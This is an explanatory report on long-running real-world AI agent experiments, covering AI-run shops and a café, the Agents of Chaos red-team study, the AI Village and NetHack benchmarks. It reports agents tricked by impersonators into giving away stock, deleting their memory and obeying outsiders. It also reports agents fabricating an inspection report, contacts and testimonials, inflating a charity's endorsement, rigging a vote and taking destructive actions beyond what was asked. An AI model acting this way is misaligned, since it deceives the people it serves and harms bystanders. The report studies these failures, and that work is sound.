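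After someone questioned the promotion, the agent calculated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the Happy Hour orders. A real supplier or an outside customer might have insisted on the agreement, but in a friendly office, cancelling undid the damage almost as completely as a reset would have.

Andon Labs also required a person to approve every purchase, so nobody ordered the MacBooks when somebody copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them for $5 each. Customers made several such attempts at each site on most days. Andon Labs welcomed them as free safety testing but acknowledged that they made the shops less realistic.

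Anthropic later let reporters in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom test the set-ups from both phases. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). It lost hundreds of dollars. Anthropic's employees had been trying such tricks for months and were losing interest, while the reporters were just starting. Some of the agent's improvement at Anthropic may therefore have come from employees trying less hard to trick it.

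### Andon Market

In the spring of 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a shop on Union Street, an expensive shopping street in San Francisco. The company wrote in its launch post that vending machines were by then "too easy" for the best models (quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*). Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine at Anthropic had done so well after six months that it became a bit boring. He also doubted that people could do much better, though this is a founder's opinion, not a measured comparison.

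*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received $100,000, a company card and the task of opening a profitable store. It chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, hired the staff and commissioned a mural. The lease lasts three years at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, so the starting budget would cover less than half of the rent.

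Luna's early mistakes resembled those of the vending machine agents, but they affected more people. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on a New York Times report, reports that errors in the staff schedule closed the shop for several days. Luna also kept ordering candles, and it bought 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff, then put them on sale.

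The first financial reports do not clearly separate spending, sales and profit. A Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting gives a loss of about $13,000 by late April, while Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes a similar sum as money that Luna had spent. Spending is different from a loss, because a shop that buys $5,000 of stock still owns the stock. In the same month, Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) called the store "reportedly profitable", which none of the later accounts support. Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, but the founders thought this unlikely.

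By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of the model's tokens, according to a reporter for the local news site SFGate quoted by Slashdot. The reporter found no other customers in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon.

The $40,000 fall probably understates what the store has cost. Five months of rent come to $37,500, and one clerk working eight hours a day at $22 an hour, the lowest wage that Spider's Web gives, would add about $26,000. Together they would exceed the fall by more than $20,000, before any spending on stock or tokens. Revenue is low, so sales probably didn't cover the difference, and Andon Labs is probably paying some of these costs from other funds. Under the same assumptions, rent and wages come to about $426 a day, which is consistent with Luna's estimate that the store needs to earn about $500 a day to break even.

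### The dismissal in August

The store drew press coverage in August when Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* calls the dismissal the first known case of an AI manager firing a person.

The agent, Luna, played a smaller part in the firing than this suggests. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then forgotten it. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but the employee kept arriving late. Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Luna at first proposed only a formal warning, then recommended dismissal after further guidance. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

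Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. Luna had lost track of its own rule, so the long delay was not necessarily a sign of kindness or caution. The employee was paid for several more months, during which the store continued to open late or run short-staffed.

The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, links the dismissal to significant financial losses. The store was already losing money before August, and nothing in the other accounts suggests that the dismissal increased its losses.

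Luna may also have less influence over daily work than its title implies. Pirate Wires quotes an employee who described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". A clerk told IEEE Spectrum, in remarks that Slashdot reproduces, that he was almost running the store himself alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back so that he wouldn't leave the sales floor unattended. He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off.

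### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 with a budget of just over $21,000. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages the café, and human baristas make and serve the coffee. Mona obtained permits, designed the menu, found suppliers and hired staff (Euronews, 2026). Mona works in cycles of about 30 minutes, so it is usually inactive when a customer walks in.

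In mid-May, the trade publication PYMNTS described the café's first two weeks under the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). An Associated Press report that PBS carried in May was less positive. The café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, according to the version in Daily Sabah, so the early loss did not prove that the café would fail.

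The latest account is worse because setup costs can no longer explain the café's losses. In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) reported in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in, before paying for coffee, wages or rent. If customers spend about $10 each, nine purchases bring in $90, compared with roughly $200 a day in the first weeks. Some early customers probably came out of curiosity and did not return.

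Mona's ordering was erratic. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with only a handful of employees. Mona also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, and bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches when fresh ones spoiled too quickly. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), the staff put Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

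Bread was a more serious problem. On some days Mona ordered too much, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Suppose a sandwich sells for $10 and its ingredients cost $3. The café loses $7 in profit for each customer it can't serve and $3 for each sandwich it doesn't sell. Its best plan is to make enough to meet demand on about 70% of days, because 7/(7 + 3) = 0.7. To follow that plan, a manager needs a record of the café's past daily sales. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said that Mona completely forgets past orders once they drop out of its context.

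### Harms that no reset can undo

Simulations can include spoiled food, angry customers and a damaged reputation, but a reset undoes all of this after the run. In the shops and the café, wasted bread is a permanent loss, and people remember how the agent treated them.

Employees have the most to lose, and some of their losses, such as a missed holiday, can't be reversed. The café's staff received messages at all hours of the night, and Mona ignored requests for leave, according to B1 TV's *În Stockholm a apărut prima cafenea administrată de AI*. At Andon Market, a worker lost their job after a process in which the AI manager had forgotten its own rules. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) also reports surveillance of staff and false statements about the store, though this too is an AI-generated summary.

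Willison objects that Mona took up the time of people who never agreed to take part in the experiment, including staff at a police permit office and suppliers who received emails marked "EMERGENCY". They can't get that time back, and a supplier may answer more slowly in future.

False records could do more lasting damage. When Andon Labs' co-founder asked one of the vending machine agents for its latest safety inspection report, the agent could not find one and made one up, with findings and a link. Only the person conducting the test read it, but in a café, an inspector or a barista might rely on such a document.

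The operators reduce these harms. Andon Labs, not Luna, employs everyone at Andon Market, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company decide what the employee receives. But the jobs pay $22 to $24 an hour without health insurance, according to Spider's Web, and the dismissed employee still lost the job. The company has told reporters that it overrules Luna only when a decision is illegal or unethical. In the case of the dismissal, though, it also prompted Luna to review the employee.

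Bad press harms Andon Market less than it would an ordinary boutique, because headlines about its useless stock can bring visitors and attention to its owner, Andon Labs. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store beyond marketing the company.

These protections are necessary, but they weaken the test. When the owner pays the bills and cancels the agent's worst promises, the agent doesn't face the full consequences of its decisions. Clerks who quietly ignore a bad instruction also prevent damage that would have counted against the agent. The more of these protections a pilot has, the less accurately its balance measures how the agent would have done alone.

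### What a single shop can show

A single pilot is enough to show that something can happen, provided the reports about it are accurate. Andon Market and the café show that current agents can obtain permits, hire people and keep a business open for months. They also reveal mistakes that a designer might not have thought to simulate, such as having eggs but no stove.

Explaining why a shop loses money is much harder. Business Today reports that the café is difficult to find and that one visitor walked past the entrance twice. A human manager with the same premises might also have struggled. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs did not run a second shop under a human manager for comparison. Even if Andon Market closed, one failure in one attempt would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%.

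The agents also change during the experiment. In April, Petersson told KTVU that Andon Labs would replace Luna's model whenever a better one became available. This makes sense for a business, but a later rise in profits could then come from the new model, more regular customers or better-chosen stock. Project Vend already had this problem because its tools and procedures changed during the experiment too.

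A proper trial comparing human and AI managers would need many similar shops, with the type of manager assigned at random and the same budget and rules for all of them. Alternating the two each week in one shop would not give a clean comparison, because the effects of each manager's decisions would carry over into the next week. The human would inherit the AI's unsold candles and annoyed suppliers, and the AI would benefit from the human's repairs.

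In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform on which other companies can hand a business over to Andon Labs' agents. It hopes to run many more real-world experiments this way than it could manage itself. But companies will decide for themselves whether to sign up, and they will probably offer businesses where they already expect an agent to do well.

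## Weeks-long sandboxes where several agents act on real systems

Each of Andon Labs' shops is run by one agent, or by a few working for the same business. Two other projects have given groups of agents their own computers, email accounts and chat channels, and let them run for weeks or months. *Agents of Chaos* was a two-week experiment in February 2026 in which researchers tried to make the agents fail. The AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025, gives its agents ordinary goals, such as raising money for charity, and anyone can watch them online.

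Both projects test finished models and do not train them. Each agent keeps notes in files and reads them at the start of a session. Nobody resets the environment between tasks, so deletions, sent messages and notes persist, and a false note can mislead the agent in every later session. The agents' computers are isolated from the operators' own machines, but the agents can use email and the web to reach people outside the sandbox who have never heard of the experiment.

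### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, files and a scheduler. Four agents ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a virtual machine with 20 GB of persistent storage and used email and the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command and edit every file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Each agent had an owner with authority over it, but many other people could talk to it.

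Twenty AI researchers volunteered to look for weaknesses. The set-up went against OpenClaw's security advice against exposing one agent to several users, so a carefully configured installation might do better. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, for which one example is enough. They did not try to estimate how often the agents fail, and they did not document every unsuccessful attempt.

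The agents were also less independent than the setup allowed. The software woke them every 30 minutes by default to look for work, but they rarely started anything on their own. Most of what they did followed a message from a person. Even the instruction to check email and respond when appropriate took days to refine, because the agent kept answering emails it had already answered.

An agent called Ash was involved in most of the serious cases. In the first, a researcher who was not its owner asked it to keep a fictional password secret and later to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its entire local email set-up after the researcher had approved this twice. The wipe cut off Ash's own access, and its owner had to reinstall the software by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's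 website. Ash could have suggested changing the password instead, which would have done no damage.

Agents also did damage by using up resources, without destroying anything. Ash was asked to monitor one file. It started two background programs with no stopping condition, then announced that the set-up was complete. When asked what would happen with ten files, it correctly described the waste and confusion, but it left the two programs running. Two other agents, Doug and Mira, each agreed to remember all their conversations with one researcher and created a file that grew with every exchange. They didn't tell their owner. The researcher then sent a series of large emails, and the mail server stopped working.

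The closest any agent came to ruin was when someone posing as Ash's owner got it to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and to hand over administrative control. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so these files contain most of what an individual agent has learned and been told. The project's logs include a recovery session, and Ash was taking part in another test the next day. The loss was therefore reparable, but only because people were watching and could restore the agent.

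In the next test, Ash adopted a set of rules that a researcher with no authority over it could change. It removed people from the Discord server and tried to make other agents shut down because the rules told it to. It refused about half the time at first but eventually complied with every instruction. If its owner had repaired only the visible damage, the rules would have remained in place and could have caused more.

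Sent messages and leaks are harder to undo than damage to software. Shortly after the two weeks had ended, Ash sent a false accusation to its whole mailing list, and within minutes several recipients asked what was going on. The accused shared a name with the villain in the Book of Esther, so probably no living person suffered, but nobody could have withdrawn the message if the name had been real. Ash also gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and the text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to disclose an invented person's Social Security number, but then passed on the email that contained it.

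Other cases ended well. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email, although the researcher presented this as a harmless challenge. Jarvis, which had leaked the private emails, refused to alter them on the server, although it had the access to do so. One agent rejected more than 14 versions of an attempt to make it spread malicious instructions or drop its safeguards. Doug taught Mira to download research papers, and they worked out together why Doug's method failed on Mira's machine.

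Doug and Mira also recognised that an email was from someone impersonating their owner. They confirmed their suspicion by asking the owner's Discord account, which the impersonator had claimed was stolen. They were right, but a thief in control of the account would have given the same answer.

### The AI Village

The agents in the AI Village have no organised opponents, so most of their mistakes are their own. Each has a computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a group chat. Sage started the project with four agents working two hours each weekday. Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, reports in *How the AI Village works* (2026) that more than 15 agents were working four hours a day by June 2026. He says the project's staff usually send a message to start each goal and one to four more during the week.

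After every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write down what it wants to remember, and the next session begins with these notes. When the notes get too long, the agent condenses them. They carry over when the goal changes, so the run continues. Useful facts can also disappear from the notes, and an agent that drops its Twitter account from them may never post there again.

The first goal was to raise as much money for charity as possible. Four agents chose two health charities and raised $1,984 in 38 days, according to a summary written by a language model and published on AI Digest, the website where Sage publishes the project. At that time, viewers could join the chat, where they helped agents that were stuck and occasionally distracted them. Viewers were also the main source of donations.

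A second fundraiser in 2026 raised only $510 from 17 donors, although the agents were much more capable. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes this mainly to weaker public interest, since viewers could no longer talk to the agents and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. During the campaign, the agents also discovered that the record they were trying to beat was eight times as high as they had remembered.

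Tekofsky reviews 16 goals and 19 models in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026). In a contest to sell merchandise, the agents took in about $200 in total. Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126, against about $40 for its competitors. The agents also persuaded 23 people to attend an event in a San Francisco park, recruited 39 people for an experiment that lacked a control condition, and gained 98 subscribers for a newsletter.

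Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks of the merchandise contest unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded these errors in its notes as software faults, which led it to interpret later wrong clicks the same way. It eventually published a plea for help from a "trapped AI". Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of the model would have behaved similarly. The project cannot test this because it runs one copy of each model with one history. Ordinary tests have an advantage here because they reset, which shows which mistakes recur from a clean start.

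Newer models wasted less time. OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets, while GPT-5.2 had not done so by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro continued through setbacks that would have led Gemini 2.5 Pro to give up.

### How errors get into the shared record

While the agents were organising the event in the park, o3 referred to a 93-person contact list that didn't exist. The other agents believed it did, and every agent spent more than eight hours, about a working day, on the search for it. The total time lost grew with the number of agents, whereas a lone agent with the same false belief would have wasted only its own time.

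Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025), suggests how o3 came to treat such things as true. When it lacked a piece of information, it often made up a plausible substitute and labeled it a placeholder. When it later condensed its notes, it kept the substitute but dropped the label. Suppose each rewriting keeps such a label 90% of the time. The chance that the label survives ten rewritings is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The made-up name or figure is more likely to survive, since it looks like the useful part of the note.

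The agents' most elaborate false belief was that a charity had adopted a tool it had actually declined. While working on a goal to reduce global poverty, Claude Opus 4.1 built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and several Claude models promoted it to charities by email. Only Heifer International answered, and it declined twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which gave them "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes a later version in which Heifer's teams were using it to check more than 100 million people.

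Opus 4.1 had the evidence to stop this. Its notes contained both Sonnet's claim and its own correct record of the rejection, and it read both before every action, but it seems never to have compared them. Better storage would not have helped, because the correct record was already in the notes.

Shared notes cannot explain all of the false claims. When the agents later promoted a puzzle game to journalists, they had no misleading report from another agent to build on. Most started out accurately but began to invent users and testimonials after five to ten emails. In about two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails for the two goals. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

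Intentional lying appears to be a small part of the problem. Sage reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about 0.06%, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it. This count excludes any intentions that the agents didn't write down or that the summaries left out.

To guard against forgetting, the agents write histories, handover notes and guides for newcomers. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, found that they seldom reread these documents and then rediscover the same lessons. She compares this with TerraLingua, a simulated world in which written records made knowledge more stable only when later agents read and reused them. A false claim in the notes an agent reads every session can keep influencing it if the correction is in a document it never opens.

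Agreement between agents can make a false claim look better supported than it is. If two agents are each independently wrong about a claim 10% of the time, both will be wrong only 1% of the time, so their agreement is strong evidence. If the second agent just repeats what it read in the first one's notes, both will be wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement adds no evidence. The agents in the Village rarely recorded where a belief had come from, so it is hard to tell the two cases apart.

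### Repairing damage and assigning blame

A second agent can also catch an error. When viewers of the Village called for a vote on whether o3 should continue to lead the event, o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking the votes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 checked them and found that 9 of 13 were against o3, which then gave up the position. This correction worked because anyone could inspect the vote count, which existed outside the agents' notes.

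In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Doug warned another agent, Mira, that a researcher's requests for files looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira had already complied, but she accepted the warning and said she would refuse in future. Shapira and colleagues could not find this resolution in her saved files. If it existed only in the current conversation, she would lose it once that conversation left her context, and the researcher would still have any information she had already given away.

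Agents spread damage through the same channels. Ash shared the outsider's rules with Jarvis unprompted, which could have given the outsider influence over a second agent. In another test, Flux read its own messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and published its source code to compare the two. Ash correctly diagnosed the confusion but did not step in. Flux recovered on its own after about six minutes.

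An agent that tries hard to make amends can do more harm than its original mistake did, because it may give up things that its owner and other users still need. Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them. When one of them complained, it offered to remove that researcher's name, which was a proportionate remedy. The researcher rejected this and each later offer, and Ash eventually deleted names and research descriptions from its memory and agreed to leave the server. It refused to show its full memory file, offering only a record of what it had removed, and it refused to erase the file, though it had at first offered to. Its owner ended the episode with one message telling Ash that it could stay.

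Human corrections do not always work. The Village's agents once spent a day looking for a document that one of them had imagined. When people told them it did not exist, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them, and they later wrote a history praising their decision to trust their shared experience. Another time, they voted an agent out of a game because of what turned out to be a technical fault. A staff member explained this the next day, but they let the vote stand, and one agent still wrongly recorded that the excluded agent had falsely claimed to have platform problems.

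People also misjudge why agents act as they do. *Agents of Chaos* reports that before the test of endless conversations, two agents exchanged message after message, and the owner panicked and shut down one of them, Flux. It later emerged that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

Responsibility can remain unclear even with complete logs. For the loss of Ash's email, Shapira and colleagues list the researcher who asked, the agent that acted, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the software and the company that trained the model. Each could have prevented the loss with a different precaution. The Heifer claim also had several contributors. Sonnet 4.5 misread an email, Opus 4.1 ignored its own notes and Haiku 4.5 exaggerated the claim further.

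A developer who wanted to train agents in such a group would have to decide how much reward each agent gets. If all of them received one score for the final result, the agent that invented a contact list would get the same reward as one that doubted it. Separate scores would require a grader to trace which agent caused which outcome, and neither project attempts this.

### People who never agreed to take part

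On Christmas Day 2025, when the Village's goal was to do random acts of kindness, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, to thank him for his work. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the events from the project's public logs. The agent found Pike's address, then wrote the email over several short sessions, noting each time what was left to do. It then checked that its count of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59 and started looking for the next recipient.

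The agent's memory notes were accurate, and it completed a job that earlier models would probably have lost track of. But it never considered in these notes whether a stranger would want the email. Pike replied publicly with a furious, obscene post. He was one of many recipients. The Village's own account, quoted in It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, mentions hundreds of unsolicited emails and complaints from two other well-known programmers.

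Willison objects to Sage letting its agents contact strangers without a person reviewing the messages, not to the agents' mistakes, which are to be expected. He argues that a human should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He later made a similar objection to the Stockholm café.

Binksmith replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently. They had email accounts so that Sage could see how well they performed real tasks, such as running a store. He thought the emails had wasted very little time but conceded that Sage should have acted when the agents began writing to charities. Sage now told them not to send unsolicited emails. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking found this response breezy, especially Binksmith's claim that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is generally valuable.

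Binksmith is probably right about the time. If 300 people each spent a minute on an email, the total would be five hours, less than a single agent lost to the imaginary contact list. But Sage chose to run the experiment and learns from it, while the people who received the emails did neither. The false claims also did a different kind of harm, because the agents used Heifer's name to persuade other charities after Heifer had turned them down. Sage published its account of those emails on 21 November, so it had a clear warning almost five weeks before the message to Pike.

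Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* notes that in the 1980s Pike himself designed a program that posted computer-generated messages to an online discussion group, where many readers thought a person had written them. That may make his anger less consistent, but it has no bearing on whether the other recipients consented.

Sage has since tightened its first instruction by requiring agents to submit the recipient and text of any unsolicited message. Staff approve the message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. Replies and messages to AI agents outside the Village need no approval. The rule still depends on the agents obeying it. As Willison acknowledged, an agent with a computer and a browser could open another email account if its official one were removed.

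Approval also changes what the project measures. The rules against contacting strangers made it harder for the agents to find donors in 2026, and a message that staff have checked is weaker evidence of an agent's judgement than one the agent sends alone. Sage can still observe that judgement by recording the requests it rejects, which show what the agent would have sent even though the message never reaches the recipient.

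An agent could be less careful if it believes that its actions affect nobody real. Late in 2025, agents in the Village more often assumed that they were in training or under evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, referred to the date "in this simulation" while using a real computer and a real email account.

*Agents of Chaos* involved fewer strangers, since its researchers had volunteered and most of the private data was invented or belonged to the group. But Ash posted on Moltbook, a public network for AI agents, and the log of its false accusation lists more than 50 agents that were contacted, whose owners had presumably not agreed to take part. The paper's ethics statement discusses the concentration of power over AI but not consent from outsiders.

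A fully simulated society avoids this problem. In 2026, Emergence AI released Emergence World, in which agents from one or more model families live together for weeks, make rules and influence each other. *EMERGENCE WORLD* (2026) presents it as a way to observe changes that short benchmarks miss, including gradual drift in behaviour and agents choosing to end their own existence. Fortune (2026) reports that the company ran five simulated worlds, each planned to last 15 days. The world populated by Claude agents remained a largely stable democracy without crime. The Grok world had 183 recorded crimes, and its population died out within four days. Each world was run only once, so the difference could come from the models or from an early accident from which the agents never recovered. Unlike the Village, the simulation can be restarted from the same state, so repeated runs could distinguish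 between these explanations.

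## Games in which death or loss is permanent

NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, has permanent death, or permadeath. When a character dies, the player starts again from the beginning in a different dungeon. The character cannot be restored, whereas people were able to restore the agent Ash after it deleted its own memory files, and Andon Labs can cover a shop's rent when sales do not. Researchers have used NetHack both to train agents and to test finished language models, so it provides some of the evidence from training that is missing for the simulated businesses.

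### One life and a new dungeon every time

In NetHack, the player must descend through more than 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor, escape from the dungeon and survive five very difficult final levels. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) reports that experts usually need tens of thousands of turns to win, and that an average winning game can take hundreds of thousands. Each game has newly generated levels, so players cannot memorise a safe route and have to learn habits that work on any level.

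The hero can also lose things for good without dying. Potions and food run out, and some dangers destroy equipment. Küttler and colleagues give the example of Medusa's Island, which is surrounded by water that rusts metal armour and erases scrolls and spellbooks. A kraken may also drown the hero. A can of grease protects against all of this. Medusa's gaze kills instantly unless the hero covers their eyes with a towel or reflects the gaze with a mirror. A player who wasted the grease or left the towel on an early level may be unprotected when the hero reaches the island thousands of turns later.

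Most deaths are nevertheless avoidable. Players call dying from a simple mistake "Yet Another Stupid Death". As of October 2020, the longest winning streak on a large public server was 61 games. A player who won 95% of the time would have only a 4% chance of a streak that long, so the best human players can remove nearly all the risk, at least with characters they choose themselves.

### What the learning environment rewards

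Küttler and colleagues connected the game to standard reinforcement learning software without changing its rules. They defined seven tasks, each with its own reward. In the main one, the reward at each step is the increase in the game's score, which early on comes mostly from killing monsters and reaching deeper levels. Gold and knowledge of magic items also add to the score. An action that uses no game time, such as walking into a wall, reduces the reward by 0.001. Dying has no penalty of its own, so the agent loses only the points it could still have earned in that game.

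The score is an imperfect guide to winning because experts can finish the game while deliberately keeping their score low. Küttler and colleagues therefore define solving NetHack as winning ten games in a row with random characters. Even an agent that won 90% of its games would meet this standard only 35% of the time.

The developers trained small neural networks on each task for a billion steps. The table shows how the reward affected the standard agent when it played the valkyrie, a strong fighter.

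| What the agent was paid for | Average length of a game, in steps | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | 1,713 | 1.1 |
| Finding the Oracle, a character deeper in the dungeon | 1,323 | 1.1 |
| Collecting gold | 1,032 | 3.5 |
| Raising the game score | 908 | 4.8 |
| Uncovering new parts of the map | 852 | 5.1 |

Death was permanent in all five tasks, yet the valkyrie lived almost twice as long when rewarded for eating as when rewarded for score. With the eating reward, it hardly ever left the first level, where the monsters are weak. The tourist, a weak character who starts with plenty of food, lasted only 423 steps when rewarded for eating, compared with 795 when rewarded for score. Küttler and colleagues note that such a character can collect the eating reward by eating all its food at the start, at the risk of choking to death.

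They also recorded how the agents died during training. Starvation and traps became less common causes, probably because the agents began to go deeper and died in fights first. In two of the tasks, the agents quickly learned not to eat rotten corpses, but food poisoning became common again towards the end of training, which suggests that agents can forget a danger they have learned to avoid. The agents also learned to kick down locked doors, but kicking a wall by mistake injures the hero, and one of the five highest-scoring wizards died that way.

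### The 2021 challenge

In 2021, the organisers of a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS invited teams to write or train a program that could win NetHack. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that 483 people or teams registered and none of their programs came close to winning. The organisers therefore ranked the entries by their median score over thousands of games.

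Programs with hand-written rules took the top three places. The best one, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300 points, nearly three times that of the best entry with a neural network but only just above what players consider a beginner's score. Trained agents had also improved, with a median score nearly five times that of the 2020 baseline.

AutoAscend's rules could interrupt each other. It stopped exploring when it noticed a monster, and it stopped fighting when the hero needed emergency healing, which could mean a potion, a spell or a prayer. It refused to fight certain monsters hand to hand, and it could write a word on the floor that scares many of them away. For food, it had three rules:

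1. Eat fresh, safe corpses until full.
2. If there are none and the hero is hungry, eat stored rations.
3. If the hero is fainting from hunger, pray for help, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

AutoAscend's developers say the food rules improved results significantly, especially for characters who are bad at fighting. Hambro and colleagues do not report a test without these rules, so it is unknown how much of the lead is due to them. AutoAscend also remembered every level it had visited, calculated damage from the game's code and identified unknown items from shop prices. The best neural entry, RAPH, also had hand-written rules for eating and exploring, and used its network only for fights. It scored about a third as much as AutoAscend, so having some survival rules was not enough to match AutoAscend's score.

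AutoAscend's rules were not especially cautious either. Its heroes fainted from hunger in about 93% of games, and roughly a third of all its games ended while the hero was unconscious. Prayer also works only so often, and an angry god killed the hero in about 200 of AutoAscend's roughly 12,000 games.

Some other teams kept their heroes on the first level to protect them from dangerous monsters. Hambro and colleagues think this contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because a hero who doesn't explore soon runs out of food. Staying there still made sense for the ranking, which used the median score and so gave no extra credit for a few very good games. One in 20 of AutoAscend's valkyries scored more than 30,000, but the median would have been the same if those valkyries had scored only 6,000.

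### Language models in the dungeon

*BALROG* (2024) tests language models on a set of games that includes NetHack. For NetHack, it replaces the game score with a measure of progress based on human games. If the agent reaches dungeon level 10, for example, the software looks up the percentage of people who won after getting that far. It does the same for the hero's experience level and uses the higher of the two percentages.

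In the first tests, OpenAI's o1-preview had the best average, 1.57%, according to BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page. GPT-4o averaged 0.37%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the best single game, which ended at dungeon level 3. These models had to choose one basic action at a time.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) introduces 78 small programs that carry out whole tasks, such as exploring a level, resting until healthy or escaping in an emergency. With these programs, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its games, compared with 3% using only basic actions. Part of the agent's caution comes from the code, which stops a task and returns control to the model when the hero loses health or a new enemy comes within reach. AutoAscend's interruptions worked in a similar way.

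The highest published results also come from agents with better memory. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a complete log of everything that had happened and let them search it with code. Its best single game, played by GPT-5.6, reached 25.7%. The previous best on the BALROG leaderboard was 20.6%, the highest of five games by GPT-6 Astra. These are single-game records, so they cannot be compared directly with the 2024 averages. They also do not mean that the agents had a one-in-four or one-in-five chance of winning, because people who get that far have usually collected good equipment that an agent may have run past.

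Fox and colleagues also had each agent play five games in a row from the same random seed and kept the log between games. The hero's death was still permanent, but the agent could look up what had killed it. The best result within five games averaged 24.5% for GPT-5.6 with the log and 13.5% without it. The highest was 40.8%. Some of the gain may come from knowing the dungeon and some from avoiding earlier mistakes, but the progress measure does not distinguish the two or show how the agents died.

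All of these results come from tests of finished models, but Cupiał and colleagues also trained two small language models on NetHack, using the change in game score as the reward. When Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-4B used the 78 programs, training raised its average score from 216 to 675 and its average depth from level 2.5 to 5.5. When it had only basic actions, training raised its score from 36 to 335, but it still rarely got beyond the second level. The reward was the same in both cases, so an agent that stays near the surface may simply be bad at finding the stairs.

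### Why permanent death does not make agents cautious

Suppose an agent earns one point for each new level it reaches, and the game stops after 5,000 steps, the limit in Cupiał and colleagues' experiments. If the agent plays carefully, it needs 1,000 steps per level and has a 95% chance of surviving each level. If it dives, running for the stairs and ignoring everything else, it needs 200 steps per level and has an 85% chance of surviving each level.

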